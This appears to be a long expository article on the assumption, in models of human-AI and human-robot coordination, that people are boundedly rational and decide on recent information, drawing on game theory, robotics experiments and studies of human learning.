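# Human bounded rationality and reliance on recent information as an assumption in models of human-AI coordination

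## What does it mean to say that a partner decides on recent information?

Models of human-AI coordination describe tasks that a person and an AI system share, where neither controls the other and the result depends on what both do. Many of these models assume that the person is boundedly rational, meaning they have limited time, knowledge and computing power, and that they decide mainly on the last few things they observed. The assumption developed in economics and game theory. Roboticists adopted it in the 2010s because a robot that works beside people has to predict what they will do.

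*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes experiments in which a person and a robot have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door or faces away from it, and the table moves only if both push the same way. The work goes better with the robot facing the door, because its forward sensor then has a clear view. The person does not know this and may prefer the other rotation. If they have pushed against each other three times, will the person give way on the fourth attempt?

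The robot should keep insisting if the person is about to yield, but comply if the person never will, since more insistence would then only stall the table and might reduce the person's trust. Whether the person yields depends largely on what they remember of earlier attempts. Someone who reacts only to the latest attempt has no more reason to yield after the third disagreement than after the first, whereas someone who remembers all three can notice that the robot has not wavered and may yield for that reason.

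### Why an AI agent needs a partner model

A person is not another motor that the robot can control, as Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out. The robot can only estimate how the person decides and predict from that. In their formulation the best robot policy π^R is the one that maximises

E[ Σ R(x_t, a_t^R, a_t^H) | π^R, π^H ]

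where x_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t^R and a_t^H are the robot's and the person's actions, R is the robot's reward and π^H is the rule by which the person acts. The person's action sits inside the reward, so the robot cannot score any plan of its own without some π^H. That rule, or the robot's best guess at it, is the partner model.

Knowing that a person is perfectly rational isn't enough to predict which rotation they will choose. As the table shows, both rotations work as long as both parties choose the same one, so each is an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by deviating alone. What has happened so far might settle which one the person chooses.

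But "what has happened so far" can take very many forms. If a person and a robot each have two options, there are four possible joint moves per round and therefore 4^t possible histories after t rounds. That is about a million histories after ten rounds and about a trillion after twenty. A complete description of the person would assign a response to each one. Neyman and Okada (2009) similarly observe that in repeated games generally, even a few actions soon produce an unmanageable number of strategies.

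The usual remedy is to cut the history to its last k steps. Nikolaidis and colleagues give the number of states that remain as

|X|^(k+1) · |A_R|^k · |A_H|^k

with |X| the number of world states and |A_R| and |A_H| the numbers of robot and human actions. For ten world states and two actions each, k = 1 leaves 400 states and k = 3 leaves 640,000. The count no longer grows with the length of the job. It still grows exponentially in k, though, and for this reason they compress the window further, down to the way of turning the table that each side used most often within it.

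### Bounded rationality

Economists had long modeled people as agents who know their options, foresee the consequences and can compute which option is best. Herbert Simon proposed replacing this agent, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), with one whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that people actually have. In chess, one of Simon's examples, a middle-game position allows roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. Simon could examine fewer than 100 by searching only for lines that led to clearly won positions.

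Very little of Simon's account of bounded rationality concerns memory. The simplifications he described were coarse payoffs (a price for a house is acceptable or it isn't), a selective search for information, and payoffs that the chooser need not rank on a single scale. A person with a perfect memory could use all of them. Simon also said he was not suggesting that people use all of these simplifications all the time, and he left open when they do. So the step from "people are boundedly rational" to "people decide on their last few observations" needs a further argument. Roboticists usually take that step by way of game theory. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) lists bounded recall and finite automata, both of which limit memory, as the two most common ways to model bounded complexity there.

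### Five different claims

People who say that a partner "decides on recent information" may mean any of five things, and the five lead to different predictions. A small game keeps them apart. In each round a person and a robot choose L or R, and they score only if they match. The robot's six moves so far, oldest first, were

L L L L R R

and the person now tries to match the seventh.

As a benchmark, take a person who uses the whole record and gives every round the same weight. Game theorists call this fictitious play: the person treats the share of past rounds in which the other player chose a move as the probability of that move, then picks the best reply. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) gives the share of move j after T rounds as

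share(j) = (number of rounds in which the other player chose j) / T

Here L has 4/6 and R has 2/6, so the person plays L.

**Bounded recall.** The person conditions only on the last k rounds. Bavly and Peretz define this exactly. A strategy s has k-recall if, for any two histories h and h′ of any length,

s(h) = s(h′) whenever the last k rounds of h and h′ are the same.

If the person goes with the majority inside the window, they choose R when k = 1 and when k = 3, where the window holds L R R. At k = 4 there is a tie, and from k = 5 onward they choose L. The definition restricts which rounds can affect the choice but doesn't specify how the person uses them, so majority rule is only one possibility.

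The letter k can also stand for a quite different limit, on how many preceding values a person uses as context when consulting a complete record of the past. In one of the models in Rubinstein (2021), *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, buyers of "order k" know how often each price followed every string of k prices over the entire past. A person of order 1 in the matching game would check what the robot did after its earlier R, find that it played R again, and choose R. If the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 repeats forever, an order-1 buyer thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, while an order-2 buyer always predicts the next value correctly.

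**Recency weighting.** The person counts every round but gives newer ones more weight. With a discount δ per round, the observation from i rounds before the latest gets weight δ^i, and the person compares the total weights for each move. For δ = 0.5, the two R moves weigh 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and all six moves together weigh 1.96875, so R has about 76% of the weight. The result depends heavily on δ. In this sequence, R's share is 1/(1 + δ² + δ⁴), which falls below one half once δ exceeds about 0.79. At δ = 0.9, R has only 41% of the weight, and the person favors L again.

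Many learning models write the same idea as a running average:

new estimate = old estimate + λ · (new outcome − old estimate)

The learning rate λ is the weight given to the latest outcome in the average, and 1 − λ corresponds to δ. *Temporal Differences*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, explains why a designer might keep λ constant: when the values being averaged are estimates that improve over time, later ones deserve more weight. But if outcomes vary, the estimate never settles on the true average. With λ = 1, only the latest outcome counts, as with a window of one. For any λ between 0 and 1, the weight on an old round shrinks but never reaches zero. Recency weighting need not come from forgetting. In *Recency, Records and Recaps*, Fudenberg and Peysakhovich found that models with heavy discounting fitted their subjects well, and that giving people a record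 of past outcomes did little to help them find the best strategy.

Under **reliance on small samples**, the person recalls a few past experiences and acts on those. In the simplest version, they draw m rounds at random from the record and follow the majority of the draw. One draw from the six moves is R with probability 2/6, or 1/3. With three draws, each from the full six, the majority is R in 7 cases out of 27, about 26%, so a larger sample brings the person's choice closer to what the full record favours. The rule doesn't favour the latest rounds. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* contrasts the easy option of using the most recent experiences with the more demanding one of using regularities in the environment. Samples don't have to come from the past. Rubinstein describes voters who ask two acquaintances how they mean to vote and treat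 the election as decided if both give the same answer.

**Finite memory states.** The limit here is on how many situations the person can tell apart, whatever their age. The standard formal device is a finite automaton, which in Rubinstein's account has four parts:

- a finite set of states;
- a starting state;
- an output rule that assigns an action to each state;
- a transition rule that gives the next state from the current state and the other player's latest action.

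An automaton with only two states can keep responding to an event from any number of rounds ago. In a game where each player can cooperate or defect, the "grim" automaton starts in a friendly state and cooperates. If the other player defects once, it moves permanently to a punishment state and defects, so a defection in round 1 still determines its action in round 1,000. A rule that uses only the other player's last k moves cannot reproduce this, however large k is, because after k cooperative rounds those moves no longer include the defection.

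*Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) accordingly treats finite recall as a special case of finite memory, since an automaton can be built to store any finite window but can also retain information from arbitrarily far back. The difference is smaller if the window also includes the player's own moves. A player who sees that they defected last round can take that as a reason to defect again, and so can keep acting on an old grievance even with a window of one round. The distinction also affects theoretical results. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) counts only the other player's moves, and its result on cooperation fails if bounded recall is replaced with automata of bounded complexity.

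In the matching game, a three-state automaton that waits for the robot's first move and then stays with that side for good yields L, while a two-state automaton that copies the robot's latest move yields R. We therefore can't predict the result just by assuming that the person has few memory states. We also have to specify what those states are.

**Inertia.** The person tends to repeat their own last choice, whatever came of it. One way to write this is

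with probability s, repeat your last choice; with probability 1 − s, use some other rule.

Inertia depends on the person's own previous move, so the robot's six moves are not enough to make the prediction. The person leans toward whichever move, L or R, they chose in round six. A related rule appears in the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model that Nikolaidis and colleagues built for the table task, where a person who disagrees with the robot switches to the robot's way with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. Inertia is easy to mistake for attention to recent events. A person who matched the robot on R in the last two rounds and plays R again may be following the robot's latest moves or repeating their own. The two explanations predict different moves only after a round in which the person and the robot chose differently.

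### What the robot should expect

Suppose R is the better side for the team, as the door-facing rotation is when moving the table, and the robot can keep playing R until the person joins it. How long that takes depends on which rule the person follows. The figures in the table are based on a record of only the six moves.

| How the person chooses | Chance of R in round seven | Further R moves by the robot before R is at least 90% likely |
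|---|---|---|
| Majority of the full record | 0 | 3 |
| Majority of the last three moves | 1 | 0 |
| Discount of 0.5 per round, then the likelier side | 1 | 0 |
| One past move drawn at random | 1/3 | 34 |
| Automaton fixed by the robot's first move | 0 | no number is enough |
| Inertia: own last choice (L) with probability 0.75, otherwise the robot's latest move | 0.25 | 8 |

A robot that models its partner with a window of three expects agreement at once. If the person actually samples single memories, the robot would meet a mismatch two times out of three, and might conclude that the person is stubborn when they are slowly adapting. If the partner is the automaton, the robot could persist forever without success. The window of three and the discount of 0.5 give the same prediction in this game, so an observer who saw only round seven could not tell which one the person used.

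### A description of people, or a way to make planning possible

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon opened two lines of inquiry that continue today, one into how people actually make decisions and the other into how to simplify the standard theories of rationality until they are tractable. The assumption about recent information belongs to both, and authors often move between them without saying so. For example, in their summary of the mathematical models, Nikolaidis and colleagues observe that the full history makes the robot's optimisation intractable, and in the next sentence that people do not have perfect recall in practice.

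These are separate reasons that need separate evidence. Experiments can show that the assumption is false as a description of people. Such a description also has to allow for differences between people. In *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, Cheung and Friedman found that some players fitted long-memory learning, some fitted short-memory learning and some fell in between. A model with a single representative player fitted the data significantly less well. Citing game theory does not provide that evidence about people. Rubinstein, who helped to build that literature, regards an economic model as closer to a story than to a prediction.

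If the assumption is meant as a simplification, it needs a different defence: that a plan made with the short history does nearly as well as one made with the long history. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies the same restriction to AI agents. It proves that if a strategy uses only a bounded window of history, the next move depends on the past only through that window, so a finite set of states is enough. The proof does not assume that people forget.

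The two uses can also lead to different choices of k. A designer who wants to describe people should set k to whatever the data support, which may differ from person to person, while one who wants the planner to run will set it as low as performance allows, often at 1. The need for a small model is also not enough reason to choose a window, because other models are small too. A running average needs one number per option, and inertia needs only the person's last choice. In a game like the one above, even random sampling from the full record needs only a count of L and R.

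## What does game theory derive from limited memory?

Researchers who model human partners often cite three papers when they say that people act on recent observations: *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* by Aumann and Sorin, *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* by Powers and Shoham (2005), and *Learning with Bounded Memory in Games* by Monte (2014). All three assume a memory limit and derive consequences from it. None reports an experiment on people, so they don't show whether people have the limit. Game theorists can also use bounded recall without intending it as a claim about people. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*, for example, uses it to study which equilibria survive when players observe each other imperfectly.

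### Forgetting and cooperation

Suppose Ann and Ben each choose X or Y. Each gets 2 if both choose X, 1 if both choose Y, and nothing otherwise. Both would prefer to settle on X. But if each expects the other to choose Y, neither gains by switching alone, no matter how often they repeat the game.

Aumann and Sorin looked for conditions under which rational players cannot get stuck like this. Their answer is a little doubt. Ann is nearly sure that Ben is rational, but allows a small probability that he is an automaton following a fixed rule, and Ben thinks the same about her. The result needs six conditions:

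- there are two players, and one pair of payoffs is better for both of them than any other;
- they repeat the game many times;
- each gives some probability to the other being an automaton;
- every such automaton responds only to its opponent's last k moves;
- the possible automata include all those that play one action forever;
- the rational players do not randomize.

As the doubt shrinks and the game gets longer, every equilibrium payoff then approaches the best one.

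The memory limit applies only to the automata that the players imagine. Ann and Ben, the rational players, have perfect recall of the game, so the theorem doesn't directly support the assumption that humans have short memories.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Ann and Ben were in an equilibrium that gave each of them a payoff of 1. Ann could start playing X in every round. Ben did not expect this from a rational Ann, so he concludes that she is an automaton and experiments to find out which one. Since the automaton forgets, his experiments reduce his total payoff by only a limited amount, however long the game lasts. He discovers that she always plays X and starts playing X too. Both now get 2, so Ann gains by deviating, which contradicts the assumption that they were in equilibrium.

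The argument requires forgetting at the step where Ben experiments. In a counterexample with three options, both players get 3 if they match on the first, 2 if they match on the second, 1 if one plays the first and the other the second, and nothing if either plays the third. Ben fears an automaton that plays the first option until he joins it and then plays the third forever. If he thinks this automaton is likely enough relative to the other possible ones, he won't join, so Ann gains nothing by switching to the first option before him, and they keep getting 2. Aumann and Sorin conclude that "people must be willing to forget past grievances."

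This is hard to carry over to a robot and a person moving a table, because the window in that model holds both sides' moves and so leaves room for grudges. Conflicting preferences also make it hard. If matching on one side gives the players payoffs of 2 and 1, and matching on the other gives them 1 and 2, each player can pose as an automaton that insists on its favorite. Aumann and Sorin show that with a rich enough set of automata, the long game then has no equilibrium without randomizing. If players may randomize, even a game in which only one pair of moves has any payoff has equilibria that yield about three quarters of the best payoff.

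### A limit that makes the partner learnable

Powers and Shoham had the more practical aim of building a program that learns to play well against others who are also adapting. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. A learner that ignores how its moves affect the opponent will always defect, because defecting scores more against any fixed behavior. Against tit-for-tat it ends up with 1 per round, when constant cooperation would have scored 3.

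To do better, the program has to learn how its opponent reacts to past play. If the reaction could depend on the entire history, the program would see each history only once and could learn nothing from it. Powers and Shoham therefore assumed that the opponent responds only to the last k rounds, since short histories recur. They made this assumption because the learner's data is limited, so their reason would hold even if everyone had a perfect memory. A follow-up paper, *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007), made the class of opponents a parameter of its success criterion.

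Their program, Manipulator, begins with randomized moves and counts what the opponent does after each k-round history. If the counts fit the model, it plays a near-best reply. It also has a strategy that offers a mutually profitable deal and punishes refusal, and it falls back on safe play if its earnings drop too low. Powers and Shoham proved that it comes close to the best achievable payoff against k-round opponents after a training period that depends on

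|A|^k / p_min

where |A| is the number of joint moves in a round and p_min is the lowest probability that the opponent gives to any action. With two options each, |A|^k is 4 for k = 1, 64 for k = 3 and 1,024 for k = 5. An opponent who makes the rarest choice 5% of the time multiplies these figures by 20. They are not literal numbers of rounds, but they show why a designer who has to learn from one person would like k to be small.

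Learning about a partner can be risky even when the partner has a short memory. The grim player, who never forgives a defection, needs to remember only the last round, including their own move. The program can distinguish this player from someone who always cooperates only by defecting once, after which the grim player will never cooperate again. Powers and Shoham suggest that a designer either exclude such partners, by assuming that partners respond only to the program's moves or play every action with some probability, or judge the program by what it could still achieve after the worst opening.

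Manipulator played other programs for 200,000 rounds per game, with only the last 20,000 scored. It did best in nearly every type of game. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a program called Godfather beat it by waiting longer for opponents to give way. Waiting longer hurt Godfather in games where it needed to adapt. A robot that keeps to its own way of turning the table faces the same trade-off, but these tests included no people, whose patience may differ from a program's.

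### Few memory states produce inertia

The player in Monte's model has only n memory states, which might stand for "trustworthy", "not trustworthy" and "unclear". The player knows about this limit and chooses the rules for moving between states accordingly.

The setting is a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. The opponent may be committed to showing heads every time, or may be an ordinary player with opposite interests. A single tails rules out the committed type, so the player moves to the lowest memory state and stays there. Heads is evidence of commitment, so the player never moves down after seeing it, but doesn't always move up. If the initial probability of commitment is below (1/2)^n in matching pennies, an equilibrium that makes real use of all the states requires the player to randomize in the middle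 ones, sometimes staying in the same state after seeing heads. Monte interprets this as testing the opponent before believing in the commitment, and calls the result inertia.

A player with this kind of inertia revises beliefs slowly and so is likely to keep acting as before. This is nearly the opposite of relying on recent information. Suppose the opponent shows tails in round 2 and heads in the next fifty rounds. A player who remembers only the last ten rounds now recalls only heads and may conclude that the opponent is committed, while Monte's player is still in the lowest state because of round 2.

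Two memory states are nearly enough in this game. With patient players, the total loss from having so little memory is at most the gap between the best and worst payoffs of a single round. But this result holds only if the committed type never slips. People slip, so a single tails from a person would be much weaker evidence that they aren't committed.

### How conventions grow out of recent play

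*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) comes closer to the assumption in partner models, because every player in its model acts on limited information about past play. Young asked how a population could arrive at a convention, which he defined in *The Economics of Convention* (1996) as behavior that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing".

In each round of adaptive play, new players from the population fill the roles in the game. Each player draws m plays at random, without replacement, from the last k rounds and chooses the best reply to that sample (Bokrantz, 2010, *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, which swaps the letters m and k). Adaptive play therefore combines a window of recent rounds with reliance on small samples.

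In the stag hunt that Bokrantz uses, two hunters get 4 each if they both go after a stag and 2 each if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that hunter gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the window is eight rounds and the sample is four of them.

| Hares in the sample of four | Expected payoff from stag | Expected payoff from hare | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | Stag |
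| 1 | 3 | 2.75 | Stag |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | Hare |
| 3 | 1 | 2.25 | Hare |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | Hare |

If everyone in the window hunted stags, every sample contains only stag hunting, so people keep hunting stags. The same holds for hares. If no one makes mistakes, the population settles on one convention or the other, depending on early play and on which rounds people happen to sample.

If players occasionally make mistakes, two mistaken hare hunts by one side within eight rounds can end the stag convention. If all rounds are equally likely to enter the sample, a player on the other side samples both mistakes with probability 15/70, or about 21%, and then hunts hares too. A few more such samples can move the population to the hare convention. Returning to the stag convention takes three mistaken stag hunts. If mistakes happen 1% of the time, two particular mistakes have a probability of one in 10,000,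 and three have a probability of one in a million. As mistakes become rarer, the population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hares, although hunting stags gives everyone twice the payoff. Young calls the conventions that persist in this limit stochastically stable.

This conclusion depends on how people use their memory as well as on its length. Bokrantz describes a variant by Hurkens in which players sample with replacement. One mistake can then appear several times in a sample, so a single mistake may move the population from either convention to the other, and both conventions persist in the long run.

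Random sampling can also help people escape repeated failures to coordinate, which a short window cannot do alone. Suppose two drivers must each choose whether to yield, and things go well only if exactly one of them does. If their past choices have always matched and both consult the complete window, they reach the same conclusion and keep failing. Different samples can lead them to different choices. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, proved that in coordination games where each player has two options, leaving out any part of the window is enough for a convention to form. But failure to coordinate can be stable if some people rely on small samples and others on large ones, according to *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023).

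In Young's *Social Coordination and Social Change* (1996), players respond to the previous period's choices, or sometimes just repeat their own, without trying to influence future play. Young argues that this is reasonable in a large population because no individual has much effect on it. This argument doesn't apply to a person working with one robot, since each can observe that its own behavior changes the other's.

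A robot can still take advantage of a partner who follows Young's rule by deliberately hunting stags after eight rounds of hares. The partner joins with a probability of about 7% after three rounds of stag hunting and about 79% after six, and is certain to join after seven. The long-run preference for hares matters little over so few rounds.

Whether a longer memory makes play more orderly depends on what people observe. *Learning dynamics with social comparisons and limited memory* (Block, Fudenberg and Levine, 2019) compares populations that learn from other people's results. When people see only how well others did and remember only the last period, play comes close to an equilibrium in most games, and equilibria in which people don't randomize are generally more stable. If people also see which actions earned those payoffs and can remember them for some time, short memories may keep play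 away from equilibrium unless the game rules out certain cycles. Long memories bring play back toward equilibrium, but may favor equilibria in which people randomize.

### How much memory does the agent need?

Suppose an agent knows exactly how its partner responds to the last k rounds. *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) showed that in an infinitely repeated game, the agent also needs only the last k rounds to choose its best move. The paper treats each possible k-round history as a point on a map, which has n^(2k) points if each player has n options. Each move by the agent leads to another point. The partner responds the same way whenever the agent returns to a point, so the best move there stays the same. The agent therefore only has to find the loop with the highest average payoff and stay in it.

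With the payoffs given earlier, constant cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 3 per round, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 2, and constant defection earns 1, so the agent should cooperate forever. To respond optimally to some partners who remember k rounds, the agent would need to remember at least k rounds itself.

When the final round is known, however, the best plan against tit-for-tat is to cooperate until that round and then defect, because the partner can no longer respond. An agent that remembers only the last k rounds also needs to know the round number to follow this plan, since those rounds look the same shortly before the end as they do at the end. Chen and colleagues proved that in finitely repeated games there may be no best reply with any fixed window of remembered rounds.

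One round of memory can be powerful. Chen and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Press and Dyson: in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where players remember only the last round, one of them can secure an unfair share of the rewards. With the same payoffs, a player can do this by cooperating with these probabilities:

- 0.8 after both cooperated;
- 0.3 after cooperating against a defector;
- 0.5 after defecting against a cooperator;
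- 0 after both defected.

Over a long game, a player must switch into cooperation about as often as out of it. With these probabilities, this balance forces the player's gain over mutual defection to be twice the opponent's. If the opponent always cooperates, for instance, the player averages about 3.29 and the opponent about 2.14, so their gains over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 2.29 and 1.14. When both sides always receive the same payoff, as in a purely cooperative task, neither can take a larger share.

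An agent usually doesn't know its partner's parameters, and to learn them it needs to remember more rounds than its partner does. Suppose that after each disagreement, a person switches to the robot's way with probability α, which is at first equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. One disagreement without a switch makes 0.2 four times as likely as 0.8. Five in a row make it 4⁵ = 1,024 times as likely. A robot that remembers only the last round can never favor 0.2 by more than four to one, however many times the person refuses to switch.

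It doesn't have to store every round, though. The numbers of disagreements and switches are enough here, just as Manipulator's counts summarize its experience. The length of the partner's window may also be unknown. *Efficient learning of multi-step best response* (2005) reports small errors in a simple prisoner's dilemma experiment, but the learner knew the opponent's memory size. With a human partner, a designer would have to find that out.

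### When no learner can guarantee cooperation

A designer might hope to avoid such assumptions by letting the agent learn about whatever partner it meets. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that this can't work for every partner. Their agent plays an infinitely repeated game with known payoffs against a partner whose strategy it doesn't know. They compare its long-run average payoff with that of the best fixed action it could have played from the start:

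regret = (payoff of the best fixed action) − (payoff the agent actually gets)

The partner in the theorem is forgiving. Whatever the agent has done before, committing to one action for good always leads to the same long-run payoff. The game has N options, with N at least 3, and pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For any learning algorithm, there is a forgiving partner against whom the regret is at least

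½ · ((N − 2)/N)²

less an amount that can be as small as one likes. This is about 0.06 for three options and 0.32 for ten, and approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The proof constructs a separate partner to defeat each type of learner. If the agent eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled, then rewards only an action the agent was unlikely to choose. If the agent never stops switching, the partner plays at random for longer than the agent is likely to persist with any action and would start matching only after that, so the agent keeps giving up too soon. An algorithm that might do either still incurs substantial regret against one of these partners.

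This is an extreme worst case. The partner needs full knowledge of the agent's algorithm, and nobody should expect a person carrying a table to behave this way. For algorithms that may or may not settle, the partner's strategy may not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether a computable learner could succeed against every computable, forgiving partner.

A guarantee against all partners still requires some restriction on them, and a memory limit is one candidate. If the partner responds only to the agent's last k moves, the agent can clear its earlier moves from the partner's memory by repeating one action for k rounds, so it knows how long a fair trial of that action must last. In fictitious play, the partner responds to the agent's whole record, so no fixed trial length is enough. After 100 rounds of L in a two-option matching game, for example, the agent needs 101 rounds of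 R before R is the majority. But an agent that knows its partner plays this way can persist with R. In *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games*, Munoz de Cote and Jennings developed a planning method for such partners, who they say need different treatment from those with bounded memory.

Discounting can also produce a fixed trial length, as a window does. If a partner discounts by 0.9 per round, seven rounds of a new move always carry more than half the total weight, whatever happened before. But a window isn't always sufficient. Loftin and Oliehoek describe two possible partners, each of whom cooperates on a different side and permanently switches to a safe option if the agent ever tries the other side. Matching yields 2 and the safe option yields 1. The agent has to pick a side before it can know which partner it has, so the best it can guarantee is an average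 of 1.5. Like the grim player, either partner could do this with a one-round window.

Loftin and Oliehoek propose restricting the reasons a partner adapts. One version assumes that the partner uses the simplest strategy that does best given their beliefs about the agent, so they would adopt a complicated reaction only if they expected it to do better than a simpler one. Another limits how many steps of "I think that you think" the partner goes through. Either would allow a partner to remember the whole game, but Loftin and Oliehoek left finding learning algorithms with guarantees under these assumptions to future work.

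## Do people's choices follow their latest outcomes?

The results above take a player's memory as given. To find out how people use their memory, researchers often leave the partner out. One person makes the same choice many times, chance decides what each option pays, and the researchers measure how much each outcome changes later choices. With no partner to teach, punish or persuade, the person's choices mostly reflect what they have learned.

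### Offers that follow the last round

Fudenberg and Peysakhovich had people try to buy an object from a computerized seller. The object is worth v to the seller and v + k to the buyer. The value of v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The buyer knows k but not v and makes a single offer b, which the seller accepts if b is at least v.

It is easy to overlook that acceptance is bad news, since the seller keeps every object worth more than the offer. Objects that sell for b are worth only b/2 to the seller on average, so the buyer's expected profit is

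(b/10) · (b/2 + k − b) = (b/10) · (k − b/2)

which is highest at b = k. With k = 3, an offer of 3 earns 0.45 on average, an offer of 5 earns 0.25 and an offer of 6 earns nothing.

In the first experiment, 190 people made 30 offers each. When k was 6, their offers in the last ten rounds averaged 6.02, almost exactly the best offer. When k was 3, their offers in those rounds averaged 5.15, and people earned only about a tenth of what the best offer would have earned. Their offers had stopped improving by then. Telling people how v was distributed made no difference.

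Existing theories didn't fit this pattern. If buyers ignored what acceptance reveals, they would offer 4 when k is 3 and 5.5 when k is 6. Another theory can explain why buyers would keep offering too little, but not too much. A running average with a high learning rate λ fit better. In that model, buyers keep an estimate for every possible offer and update it with what the offer would have earned in the latest round. At λ = 1, only the latest round counts, so buyers offer exactly what the last object was worth. Objects are worth 5 on average whatever k is, so offers also average about 5. Offering about 5 is a costly mistake when k is 3 but a very small one when k is 6.

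But a buyer who recalled one earlier round at random would also offer 5 on average, so the averages don't show that the latest round matters most. The changes from round to round are better evidence. After a rejection, buyers raised their next offer by about 0.4. In a second experiment, 75 people learned v even when the seller rejected their offer. The extra information did not improve their offers, but it gave Fudenberg and Peysakhovich a cleaner test because buyers had no influence on which values they saw. A very high or very low v shifted the next offer and had no detectable effect on the two after that. By two standard statistical criteria, the best model included only one past round.

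In the third experiment, with 273 people and k = 3, seeing more outcomes helped buyers only when the outcomes were averaged for them. A control group traded with one seller per round and offered 5.02 on average in the last ten rounds. A second group traded with ten sellers at once, saw a record of all ten transactions and offered 5.22. A third group also had ten sellers but saw only the average profit and the average value of what they had bought. They offered 4.02, which was still too high but earned them considerably more.

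But the λ that fits the average offers is too high for individual buyers. With λ at 1, an offer should move one for one with the latest value, and Fudenberg and Peysakhovich acknowledge that people reacted far less strongly. A model can therefore fit the average while exaggerating how closely people follow their last outcome. The same problem arises in a larger dispute about rare events.

### Rare events and small samples

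Rare outcomes are seldom among the latest few, so people who rely on those few will often act as if rare outcomes didn't exist. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found this kind of behavior in an experiment with 100 students. Half read a description of two options. The other half sampled payoffs from two unlabeled buttons as many times as they liked, then made one choice for real money.

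One option paid 4 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise, and the other paid 3 for certain. The gamble was chosen by 36% of the people who read a description of the options and 88% of those who had sampled them. The difference reversed when the rare outcome was a good one: 48% of the people who read the description chose a 10% chance of winning 32 over a certain 3, compared with 20% of those who had sampled.

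Much of this comes from people never seeing the rare outcome, rather than forgetting it. They made a median of only 15 draws across both buttons, and 18 of the 25 people who could have drawn the 32 never saw it. A sample of m draws misses an event of probability p with probability (1 − p)^m. Erev points out in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that most samples of up to 13 draws don't contain a 5% event.

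Hertwig and colleagues also found signs of recency. The second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half predicted 59%. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later pooled data from more than 6,000 people and found recency only when people decided for themselves when to stop drawing. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, early and late draws predicted choices about equally well. One possible reason is that people stop when they see something decisive, so the last draws look especially influential even if the person gives every draw the same weight.

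A person who shares a task with a robot usually can't try out the options before deciding, because every choice has consequences. Rare events lose influence in that situation too. Erev describes people who chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 5% chance of losing 20. Before any feedback, they were about evenly split. After five rounds with feedback, they took the gamble 65% of the time.

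This underweighting of rare events fits several of the five claims equally well. A short window usually contains no rare event, a high λ soon makes a past rare event irrelevant, and a small random sample usually misses rare events. To tell these claims apart, researchers have to look at individual choices in sequence.

### One data set, two accounts of memory

Two groups of researchers examined this question using the same data and reached different conclusions. The data, published by Yakobi, Cohen, Naveh and Erev in 2020, are the choices of 246 online workers, who each faced two or three versions of a task with 100 trials per version. On every trial they chose one of three options and then saw what all three had paid. A "tax" reduced the payoff of the medium-risk option. The table shows a version with a high tax.

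| Option | Usual payoff | Chance of losing 20 instead | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | none | 0.60 |
| Medium risk | 1.2 | 3% | 0.56 |
| High risk | 1.5 | 6% | 0.21 |

In this version, the safe option has the highest average payoff, but the high-risk option pays the most on about 94% of trials. Most people preferred the high-risk option to the safe one, which Yakobi and colleagues attributed to reliance on small samples.

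Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, proposed an explanation that requires less memory. In their model, a person stores only a running average for each option, updated with learning rate λ. The person picks the option with the highest average, except on a certain share of trials, when they choose at random. Spektor and Wulff estimated λ and this error rate for each person separately and found two groups. About 32%, whom they call myopic, had a λ of at least 0.85, which gives the last two outcomes about 98% of the weight or more. Another 64% had a λ of 0.15 or less, so older outcomes still counted. Hardly anyone fell in between. A single λ of 0.16 reproduced the average choices of all 246 people well, but according to Spektor and Wulff it described almost none of them individually.

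Accidents, the losses of 20, also affected the myopic group's choices for less time than the other group's. Right after an accident, the odds that a myopic person would choose the safe option were 2.6 times as high as usual, but the effect had disappeared one trial later. In the other group, the odds were 2.3 times as high at first and still about 1.4 times as high on each of the next two trials.

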